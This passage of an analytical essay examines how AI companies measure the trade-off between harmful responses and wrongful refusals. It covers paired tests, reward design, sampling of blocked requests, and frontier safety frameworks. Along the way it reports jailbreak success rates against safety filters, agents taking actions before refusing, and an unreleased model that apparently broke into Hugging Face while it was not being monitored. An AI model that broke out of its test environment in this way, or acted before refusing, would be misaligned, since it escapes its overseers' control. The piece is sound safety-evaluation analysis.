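A frontier plot shows the harmful-response rate on one axis and the over-refusal rate on the other, with a point for each system. The best systems are near the corner where both rates are zero. A system is on the frontier if no other system on the plot has a lower rate on one axis without a higher rate on the other.

Anthropic's paired results for claude.ai provide enough data for a small plot. Applying the signal detection formulas to them gives approximate values for discrimination (d′) and threshold (c). A lower c means a stricter system.

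| Model on claude.ai | Harmful-response rate | Over-refusal rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.80% | 1.54% | 4.6 | −0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.46% | 0.47% | 4.8 | 0.21 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.46% | 0.59% | 5.1 | −0.04 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.47% | 0.34% | 5.3 | 0.05 |

Opus 5 gives more harmful responses than Sonnet 5 and refuses fewer harmless requests. The two models distinguish harmful from harmless requests about equally well, so they differ mostly in their threshold for refusing. Fable 5.1 makes fewer errors of both kinds than either because it distinguishes the requests better. Strictly speaking, both Fable models are on the frontier, because Fable 5's harmful-response rate is 0.01 percentage points lower than Fable 5.1's, but a gap that small is probably noise.

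Suppose a company uses Sonnet 5 and its customers complain about refusals. If it loosened the model to Opus 5's threshold, the over-refusal rate would fall to about 0.6%, but the harmful-response rate would more than double, to about 1.9%. If it switched to Fable 5.1, both rates would fall, at whatever extra the better model costs. (The estimates for a looser Sonnet 5 assume that its suspicion scores follow bell curves.)

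Better discrimination between harmful and harmless requests shifts the frontier itself, rather than just moving a system along it as a change of threshold does. If a company checks a new release and finds that wrongful refusals fell and harmful responses rose, it can conclude that at least part of the change came from a looser threshold, even if it announced the release as an improvement in judgement.

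The frontier on a plot shows only the best results from the tested systems. It moves when a better model comes out and can move when somebody changes the prompts, so points from two different tests don't belong on the same plot.

Training on matched prompts can also help to move the frontier. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes pairs that keep the same event or institution and change only what the user wants. The harmless prompt asks for a factual explanation, while the harmful one asks the model to argue for something or persuade people of it. Training on these pairs sharply reduced wrongful refusals near the boundary, and the model still refused most of the harmful requests. A model can't learn this distinction from topic words alone, because both prompts in a pair contain them.

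### Rewarding help within safety limits

Paired tests usually assume that each request deserves either an answer or a refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show a problem with this assumption in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked OpenAI's o3 for the electrical details needed to set off a firework charge from a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise but refused when it began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although both versions asked for the same information.

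A paired test might label the first wording harmless and the second harmful, and give o3 full marks for both. Someone planning to build a bomb would only have to use the first wording. Telling innocent-sounding requests from suspicious ones is useful, but it doesn't stop a user who knows how to sound innocent.

OpenAI's answer was safe-completion training, which judges what the model writes instead of what the user seems to intend. The model learns to choose between a full answer, general guidance that leaves out the dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and learns from their scores, each reply gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. Its reward is their product:

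r = h × s

Suppose full instructions for a dangerous task score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general safety guidance scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training strongly favors safe, useful answers over refusals. If OpenAI had instead averaged the scores with 70% of the weight on safety, the refusal would have earned 0.73 and the guidance 0.88, so the incentive to improve on a refusal would have been much weaker.

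To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. They gave both about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use and collected four replies to each. An AI grader marked every reply safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also classified the prompts as benign, malicious or dual-use (the user's purpose was unclear).

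The model trained on safe completions was safer than the refusal-trained one on dual-use prompts, and about as safe on the others. Its safe replies were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and scored over a full point higher for helpfulness on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts came from more useful refusals, as the grader had already excluded any reply that broke the rules. On this scale, a flat refusal scores 1, a reply that adds safety information scores 2, and one that suggests suitable alternatives can score 3.

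In OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, though those models differ in many other ways. They also found that GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies were less severe than o3's, a benefit that a harmful-response rate would not measure.

Each model's helpfulness score averages only its own safe replies. If a model gives unsafe replies to the most difficult prompts, those prompts drop out of its average. The helpfulness and safety scores therefore make sense only together, like the two error rates in an ordinary paired test.

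OpenAI loosened its written policy as part of the same work. The old rules on wrongdoing required the model to refuse anything too close to "advice or instructions", while the new ones forbid replies that would make harm materially easier. For example, ChatGPT can now give a broad overview of how car thieves work. OpenAI justified the change by arguing that reasoning models can handle finer distinctions than early chatbots could. That is a much better reason than a low harm score, because it concerns the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

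### How a combined score brings the misreading back

A buyer choosing between dozens of models will often want one number. The trouble is that a combined score can hide the very difference that a paired test measures. Suppose an index gives a weight of 0.7 to refusing harmful requests and 0.3 to answering harmless ones. (These weights are illustrative and are not taken from any real index.)

| System | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Combined score |
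|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 98% | 60% | 86.6 |
| Permissive | 85% | 92% | 87.1 |

The two systems score almost the same but need opposite corrections. The strict one refuses 40% of harmless requests, and the permissive one lets through 15% of harmful ones. Their d′ values are about 2.3 and 2.4, so they distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost equally well and differ mainly in their thresholds.

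If the strict system used the permissive system's threshold, its harmful-response rate would rise from 2% to about 17%, but its combined score would fall by only about one point, to 85.7. A manager who watched only the combined score could overlook this eightfold increase in harmful responses.

The weights also reflect a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, cutting the harmful-response rate by one percentage point raises the score as much as cutting the over-refusal rate by 2.3 points. The strict system would get its best possible score, about 89, by letting through 6% of harmful requests and refusing 22% of harmless ones. A company that maximised this score would therefore more than triple the system's harmful-response rate.

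Artificial Analysis gives refusals more weight because its index covers harms that almost everyone condemns. This is a good reason, and the weighting makes the index less likely than an equal average to reward dangerous loosening. But a reader who sees only a middling score still can't tell which error caused it. A reader who also has the refusal rate and the weights can calculate the other rate. In the example, a score of 86.6 and a refusal rate of 98% give the 60%.

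*CyberDualEval* (2026), which tests whether models help with cybersecurity tasks, uses a simpler formula. It adds the share of harmless requests that a model answers to the share of harmful requests that it refuses, then subtracts 1. A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero. The illustrative index would give a model 70 points out of 100 for refusing everything.

On this measure the strict system scores 0.58 and the permissive one 0.77, so the formula separates them. But a third system that refused only 60% of harmful requests and answered 98% of harmless ones would also score 0.58. Changing the formula only changes which systems get equal scores, so a company should always publish the two rates beside the combined score.

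### Choosing the harmless requests

An over-refusal rate can mislead as easily as a harm rate. *The Safety Operator* (2026) describes how researchers built 200 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Models wrongly refuse almost no harmless prompts that are openly protective, such as requests to explain security measures, so the researchers wrote ambiguous ones that used the same sensitive words as their harmful counterparts. Over-refusal rates on these prompts were about 18–20%.

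Both kinds of prompt are harmless, so a product manager who wants looser rules could accurately cite 20%, and a safety team that opposes them could accurately cite 0%. Choosing between the figures requires knowing how often real users send each kind. If one request in 200 resembles the ambiguous prompts, a 20% over-refusal rate on them means the system wrongly refuses about one request in 1,000. That overall rate is much lower, but a nurse or a security researcher whose ordinary work falls into the ambiguous group may be refused far more often.

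*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) warns that false refusals "push developers to loosen safety constraints", which can make the product less safe overall. A paired test gives those developers a false refusal rate to cite as a reason for loosening them, and they can quote it without the harm rate that should be reported with it.

Taken alone, a high over-refusal rate has several possible explanations, as does a low harm rate. The threshold for refusing may be too strict, the system may be poor at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or the testers may have picked unusually confusing prompts. Loosening the threshold is the obvious remedy only in the first case. If the prompts are unrepresentative, as OR-Bench's hard ones were, ordinary users may hardly notice the improvement from loosening it.

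### Disputed labels and unreliable judges

Testers must decide which requests are harmless before they can count wrongful refusals. *OVERT* (2025), a test of over-refusal in image generators, acknowledges that people from different cultures will disagree about what is harmless, and leaves out prompts that someone could easily misuse. Artificial Analysis likewise omits subjects such as manipulation, where the right reply is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context.

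These choices make the labels more reliable, but they also remove the requests that companies argue about most. People at Meta and OpenAI disagreed about romance and erotica for adults, which some people consider harmless and others don't. Probably hardly any of them wanted looser rules on nerve agents, so a test limited to universally condemned harms would have given them little guidance.

Doubtful labels can bias a result in either direction. Yuan and colleagues found that the AI grader that sorted their prompts tended to label arguably dual-use requests as malicious. If a test treats such requests as harmful, a model that refuses them earns credit for what may be overcaution. Anonto and colleagues had the opposite problem. They kept a "harmless" prompt only if three automated filters gave it a middling average safety score, so some of these prompts may deserve a refusal.

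Judging the replies is also difficult. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* scores refusal and harm separately, because a model that doesn't refuse may still misunderstand the question or give a vague, useless reply. Anonto and colleagues identified refusals by looking for phrases such as "sorry" and "can't". That method could count a reply as a refusal even if it began "I'm sorry you're going through this" and then answered the question in full.

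Even a genuine refusal by an agent may come too late. 凤凰网 reports that in 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, models took an action before refusing. A paired test that checked only the final message would count those as correct refusals. Models that began by using a tool went on to comply 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began by replying in words.

### When the wording changes the answer

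Two models with the same over-refusal rate can differ greatly in how consistently they refuse. Anonto and colleagues started with 2,000 prompts and reworded each one five ways without changing its meaning, keeping only versions that passed checks on similarity and safety. They then compared each prompt a model refused with the five most similar prompts it had answered. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of the prompts. The researchers classed 41% of Mistral's refusals (about 204 of 499) as severely inconsistent, but only two of Qwen's 500.

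The measure is indirect, since it uses differences in how the model processes the words of each pair. Still, it could matter a great deal when deciding whether to loosen the refusal threshold. If Qwen refuses a whole kind of harmless question, a developer can find that kind and retrain the model on it. But if Mistral's refusals depend on small, incidental details of wording, a looser threshold will remove some of them and leave others that are equally arbitrary, because no particular subject was causing them.

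Users can take advantage of inconsistency too. When Arena counted a request as successful if any of five identical attempts worked, M3.1 Flash's compliance rate rose from 44.2% to 68.3%. Harmful responses are therefore easier to obtain than the rate for single attempts suggests. Wrongful refusals are also easier to get round than their published rate suggests, because an honest user can ask an inconsistent model again and may lose only a minute.

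M3.1 Flash tended to respond to the same request in the same way each time, so its five attempts at each request provide less evidence than new requests would have. If the attempts had been independent, about 95% of the requests would have succeeded at least once, but the actual figure was much lower.

### Which designs are hardest to misread

A test that reports the two rates separately is harder to misread than one that combines them. Results for each subject are better still, because they show where a model is too strict. FORTRESS therefore gives managers more information than a single index does. Yuan and colleagues' design has the further advantages of using real prompts and giving credit for partial help. Its weakness is that OpenAI wrote the policy, trained the models and graded the replies, so outsiders have to trust the company at every stage. An outside tester such as Artificial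 Analysis avoids that problem but has no access to the private conversations that would make its prompts representative.

Paired tests don't measure whether a chatbot is dull or whether people will keep using it. A low over-refusal rate would not have contradicted the reported complaint that Meta's bot was boring, but it would have suggested that refusals were not the cause. A manager whose real aim is higher engagement could ignore that result, but would find it harder to describe looser restrictions as a correction for overcaution.

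Artificial Analysis hopes that its index will help decision-makers choose suitable models. The experiments described here tested only models, however, so they don't show whether paired scores lead managers to better decisions. There is some reason to doubt it. Near-miss stories in Dillon and Tinsley's Mars rover exercise swayed people who already had the failure data, and managers might give a second error rate just as little attention.

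Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by describing the strict and permissive systems to working product managers and asking each manager whether to loosen the product. One group would see only the harm rate, another only the combined score, and a third both error rates. If 60% of those who saw only the harm rate chose to loosen the permissive system, compared with 40% of those who saw both error rates, about 100 managers per group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

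## Measuring what safeguards prevent, and setting rules for loosening

Paired tests use prompts that somebody wrote or selected. A company with a running product can also measure how much harm a safeguard stops and how much harmless material it blocks in real requests and posts. These measurements are better evidence of overcaution than a low harm rate, and the company can use them to set rules in advance for when it may loosen a safeguard.

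### Testing with and without the safeguard

The simplest way to measure what a safeguard contributes is to run the same private test with and without it. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers did this for filters against weapons questions, attacking Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 computer-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules). The filters cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points.

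The 86% shows that the 4.4% was mostly due to the filters. A manager who saw only the 4.4% might have concluded that the model hardly needed them.

Overlapping safeguards can make this comparison misleading. Suppose 1,000 dangerous requests reach a chatbot with two filters, and each filter would stop the same 900. With both running, 100 requests get through. If the company switches off either filter, still only 100 get through, so each looks useless in its own test. If it removes both, all 1,000 get through. A company that wants to remove two safeguards has to test the system with both switched off.

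### Trial groups

To learn how people will behave once it removes a safeguard, a company can randomly assign users to different rules and compare the groups, since a private test can't show this.

Twitter did this with a message that asked people to reconsider a reply its software judged offensive. Some users got the message, while a control group who wrote similar posts did not. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) found that the prompted users posted 6% fewer offensive tweets. Part of the effect came later, because people who had seen the message went on to write fewer offensive posts. Counting only the posts that users withdrew on the spot would have missed this later effect.

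When a company loosens a rule, it can keep a small random group of users on the old one. If harm rises equally in both groups, something other than the new rule probably caused it. Such a group could have helped Meta separate the effects of its January 2025 changes from those of wars, elections and new reviewer training. The comparison would have been imperfect because users see each other's posts, so a politician would receive the same threats whichever group she was in. Assigning whole communities or regions to one rule reduces this problem but leaves fewer units to compare.

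Companies can also measure a safeguard's effect by comparing cases just above and just below its existing threshold. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2023), Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West did this with 412 million Facebook comments. Comments that scored just above the threshold for deletion were nearly identical to those just below it, so differences in what happened next probably came from the deletion. In threads of up to 20 comments, deleting one comment reduced later rule-breaking, even by other people. This method doesn't require withholding a safeguard from anyone who would otherwise have had it. It measures the effect only near the threshold, but the comments just above the threshold are the ones a slightly looser rule would leave up.

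Some trials would be unethical, such as withholding a suicide safeguard from a random group of teenagers to see how many come to harm. Experiments on rare, serious harms also need very large groups. Suppose a harm affects one user in 100,000 each month, and a looser rule would double that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change within a month, the company would need about 2.4 million people in each group, and the looser rule would harm about 24 more people in that time. That might be acceptable for a rule on swearing in fiction but not for one on self-harm, where the company has to rely on expert review and private tests.

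### Sampling what the system blocked

To find out whether a safeguard is overcautious, the most direct method is to look at what it blocked. Reviewers take a random sample and count how many of the items were harmless. If 60 of 400 sampled blocks were harmless, about 15% of all blocks were mistaken, give or take 3.5 percentage points. The margin comes from the usual formula for a share p in a sample of n:

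margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The remaining 85% is the system's precision, the share of blocked items that really were harmful. Recall is the share of all harmful items that the system blocked, or 100% minus the harmful-response rate. Managers can therefore infer high recall from a low harmful-response rate, but they need precision and the over-refusal rate to judge whether the system blocks the wrong things.

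Recall takes more work to measure than precision, because reviewers have to look for rare failures among the items the system allowed. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests in a week and blocks 10,000. At 85% precision, 8,500 of those blocks were right. Reviewers then check 2,000 of the 990,000 allowed requests and find two harmful ones, which suggests that about 990 harmful requests got through in total. Recall would be about 90%, but because that estimate rests on only two cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 99%. Checking more of the requests that came close to being blocked would narrow the range.

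The sample of blocks shows what share were mistaken, which a low harm rate can't show because it would look the same whether that share was 2% or 60%. The sample also supplies 60 examples of mistaken blocks. If 45 of them come from novelists writing crime scenes, engineers can adjust how the filter handles fiction without changing its other settings.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they label 5% of correct blocks as mistaken and 5% of mistaken blocks as correct, an observed 15% rate of mistaken blocks corresponds to a true rate of about 11%, because there are many more correct blocks to mislabel. A second reviewer can help estimate how often reviewers err. The sample also leaves out people who have stopped asking because they expect a refusal. Reading private conversations requires strict limits on who sees them.

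Precision can also fall because a safeguard has succeeded. Suppose the filter discourages attackers, and harmful requests drop from about 9,500 a week to 950. The filter still catches 90% of them, about 850, and still wrongly blocks about 1,500 harmless requests. Its precision has fallen from 85% to 36%, but it treats honest users as it did before, with the over-refusal rate unchanged at about 0.15%. A manager who looked only at precision might wrongly conclude that the filter had become overcautious and remove it, which could bring the attackers back.

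### Running a looser rule silently

Before loosening a filter, a company can run the looser version in the background, where it records decisions but doesn't carry them out. Amazon's cloud business, for example, lets customers set a website firewall rule so that it only counts the traffic it would otherwise block. The same method works for a looser rule.

In the example, suppose the looser filter would have blocked 8,000 requests instead of 10,000. The company needs to know how many of the other 2,000 are harmful. Reviewers sample 400 of them and find 240 harmless and 160 harmful. Loosening the filter would therefore let through about 1,200 more harmless requests a week and about 800 more harmful ones, nearly doubling the number of harmful requests that get past it.

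Those figures matter more than the average. The strict filter was right in 85% of all its blocks but in only 40% of the ones the company is thinking of giving up. The decision depends on how serious the 800 harmful requests are, so reviewers should grade them by severity. For a chatbot, they can also privately generate answers to the blocked requests, since a harmful request may draw a harmless reply.

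A silent test doesn't measure how users would react to a looser filter. They may notice the change and send more of what the filter now permits, and a conversation that would have ended in a refusal may continue for weeks. The test is therefore best for ruling out bad changes, and a good result justifies a small live trial.

### What the EU requires platforms to publish

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to measure their moderation mistakes. Under Article 15, they must publish regular reports on content moderation that include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated tools and the safeguards they apply to those tools. They must also publish how many complaints they received about their decisions and how many decisions they reversed. The smallest companies are exempt. Platforms with at least 45 million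 monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break the accuracy indicators down by official language.

The language figures are useful because a filter trained mostly on English can be much worse in Estonian, and a single average would hide this. But the Act does not define the rate of error, so one company could report only the share of its removals that were wrong, while another could also count the harmful posts it missed.

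A platform needs a random sample of its removals to estimate how many were wrong, because the removals that users challenge may not be representative. People with a good case are probably more likely to complain, so a platform might reverse 40% of challenged removals even if only 15% of all its removals were wrong. Many people whose posts it wrongly removed will never complain. A manager could use the 40% to argue for looser rules, or the small number of complaints to argue against them.

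### Writing the rule before the result

Even when the measurements are good, managers can choose the one that suits them. Suppose a filter is not overcautious in any of 20 subject areas, but each area has a 5% chance of looking overcautious by luck. If the areas are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look overcautious. A company can avoid this kind of selection by writing down, before anyone sees the results, which figure would justify loosening the filter.

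Such a rule for the example might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Grounds for loosening | In a random sample of blocks, at least 10% are mistaken even at the low end of the margin |
| Limit on new harm | In the silent test, most of the newly allowed requests are harmless |
| Separate limits | Nothing changes for possible minors, or for weapons, suicide and child abuse |
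| Staged release | 1% of users for two weeks, then 10%, then everyone except a group on the old rule |
| Reversal | The old setting returns if most newly allowed requests in a weekly sample are harmful |
| Sign-off | A named executive outside the product team signs, with the figures attached |

The filter meets the first two conditions, since at least 11.5% of its blocks were mistaken and about 60% of the newly allowed requests were harmless. The third condition is still necessary because, even if none of the 400 requests in the silent test was severe, the rule of three means the true rate could be as high as 0.75%, or 15 severe requests a week. Loosening the rules on weapons requires evidence specific to weapons, not an average over all subjects. Minors need separate limits because software can't reliably identify them, as Meta and OpenAI both found.

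The reversal condition works only if the company can see which requests the new rule allows that the old one would have stopped. The company can keep the old filter running after the change to mark those requests without blocking them. Facebook lacked this kind of comparison in December 2020, when it relied on warning signs that its own safeguards were suppressing.

The old setting should return automatically, so that anyone who wants to keep the looser rule has to argue for it. Loosening a rule should require a named person's signature. Under Google's quota program, a change went ahead if nobody objected, and this led to an outage that nobody had been warned about. A named person can refuse to sign, and if she signs, others can later ask her why.

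Anthropic has used a written test of this kind, though to strengthen its safety work. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a deadline of 1 January 2027 and calls for a report comparing the two sets of findings. The company declared success in October. Setting the comparison in advance made it harder to switch to an easier one later, but Anthropic itself still judged which findings were "more substantial in aggregate".

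### Frontier safety frameworks

Several AI companies have written rules that link test results to safeguards. A frontier safety framework is a company's published plan for managing the most severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons. Twelve companies had one when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve defined levels of dangerous capability, and nine set conditions for halting a release.

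Most of these rules take the form "if a model can do this, we must add that safeguard". Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model that reaches the "High" level needs robust safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A model that falls short of a level can therefore have lighter safeguards. A reassuring result then leads to less protection, much as it does when people misread a harm score.

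The reasoning is sounder here because capability tests measure something different. A harmful-response rate may be low only because the safeguards are working, while a capability test is meant to show what the model could do for someone who had got past them. If the model can't help anyone make a weapon, a filter for weapons questions prevents little and still inconveniences chemists.

The inference still depends on how hard the testers tried. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound because users may later find ways to get more out of the model. It sets the performance levels for some tests in advance. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a level, it has also treated the model as having crossed it. Each approval must include a written justification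 listing foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold, which is close to a trigger for reversal.

Anthropic has also taken the stricter course when it was unsure whether a model required it. In 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its capability threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

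During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Pachocki described a misjudgement rather than a particular test score, but a misleadingly low score would have had the same effect.

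OpenAI then made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The new system checks every token, a small piece of text that a model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to computing costs, so a company has a strong incentive to believe that a model doesn't need it.

The same kind of rule can also force a company to tighten its safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical level for cybersecurity and therefore required stronger safeguards. OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training. A framework that can require tightening constrains managers more than one that only ever confirms a release.

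The frameworks are often vague about who applies the rules. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Many companies promised to act "as appropriate", which outsiders can't check. The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company could behave better or worse than its score.

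At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team behind that work, its preparedness team, in July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The disagreement closely resembles the one over Facebook's civic integrity team. A rule that relies on expert advice is less useful if the experts no longer work together.

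### When a rival's weaker safeguards count

Some frameworks also let a company lower its safeguards because of what a competitor has done. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies referred to this idea, explicitly or implicitly. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high- or critical-capability model without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to acknowledge the change publicly and to stay more protective than the other developer.

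Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Part of the change from that policy was in what the scale measured, since the older limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while the newer levels describe what a model can do before safeguards are applied. The competitor clause, however, did loosen the rules.

The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard prevents little if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. If only one company keeps a strict filter, it may lose customers without making the world safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a choice between a fixed historical standard, which is consistent but could handicap a careful developer, and a standard that moves with the rest of the industry.

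Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can know enough to use the moving standard safely. The company would have to establish how capable the rival's model is and how good its safeguards are, but companies keep much of this secret and have trouble judging even their own models.

The number of users also matters. Suppose a rival with 10 million users gives harmful mental health advice to one in 10,000 of them, or 1,000 people. A company with 500 million users does so for one in 100,000, or 5,000 people. If it loosened its safeguards to match the rival's rate, that number would rise to 50,000. Similar advice was already available from the rival, but most of these people were not using it. The argument that loosening adds little harm because the same output is available elsewhere works better for determined attackers, who will go wherever the safeguards are weakest.

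Attackers who already have one weak model may still gain from a second. Williams and colleagues warn that people can combine models with different strengths, as the testers at Trajectory Labs did to get their exploits.

Small adjustments can also add up. If six successive changes each raise total risk by 10%, it ends up 77% higher, even though each company calls its own change minor. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits each step, but that limit loosens whenever the other developer lowers its standard.

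Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, because if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

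Under the policy, Anthropic now promises to delay development of its most capable models, if necessary, in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic has yet to match them. Neither promise applies if a close rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in that case, but that leaves the decision to its judgement.

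Under the policy, Anthropic still plans to maintain or improve its present protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever other developers do. The chief executive and a named Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve its risk reports. If a comparison with competitors is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must also approve the report. In it, Anthropic must explain how the comparison affected the decision and acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms.

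These checks put the reasoning under more scrutiny than OpenAI's clause does, because people further from the product have to accept it. Still, both clauses depend on facts about a rival. A company can learn whether its own filter is making mistakes by sampling the requests it blocks, but not by observing that a rival's filter is weak. If it loosens its filter in response to the rival's, it accepts more risk, whether or not it was overcautious before.

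### Slow rules and rewritten rules

The usual objection to fixed rules is that they adapt too slowly. If a rule had required a three-month trial before Anthropic could relax Fable 5's biology filter, legitimate researchers would have waited longer for no obvious benefit, since engineers could already see that the filter was too broad.

Rigid schedules can also make the evidence worse. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. The company once finished an evaluation three days late, which it said had allowed better testing, and it then extended the interval to six months. It also dropped a requirement for a fixed safety margin between what a model could do and the level that triggered new safeguards, because nobody could yet predict that margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but the changes also made the rules easier to meet, and an outsider can't easily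 tell how much each consideration influenced the company.

Another change came at a more awkward time. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The company said the threats did not warrant that protection. That may be correct, but a rule does little to constrain a company that can change it the week before it takes effect.

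Rewriting rules can also make them stricter. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because most of it dated from 2023 and no longer fit the systems it was building. The Hugging Face breach had shown that the old arrangements were too weak, and waiting for a scheduled review would have been foolish.

A company can answer much of the objection by making safeguards easier to tighten than to loosen. It can let staff tighten a safeguard immediately and explain why afterwards, but require evidence and signed approval before they loosen one. It can also delay changes to the rules for loosening, so that nobody can alter the conditions for a decision already in progress. The process can be longer for more serious harms, with days for swearing in fiction and months for weapons.

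Anthropic's policy sets some rules for how it can be changed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes each new version with a log of what changed. But the company is allowed to publish a new version on the day it takes effect, which gives outsiders no time to object beforehand.

California law adds some outside pressure by requiring large AI developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish a justification within 30 days. A company can therefore avoid a fine for breaking a rule by changing the rule first and explaining why.
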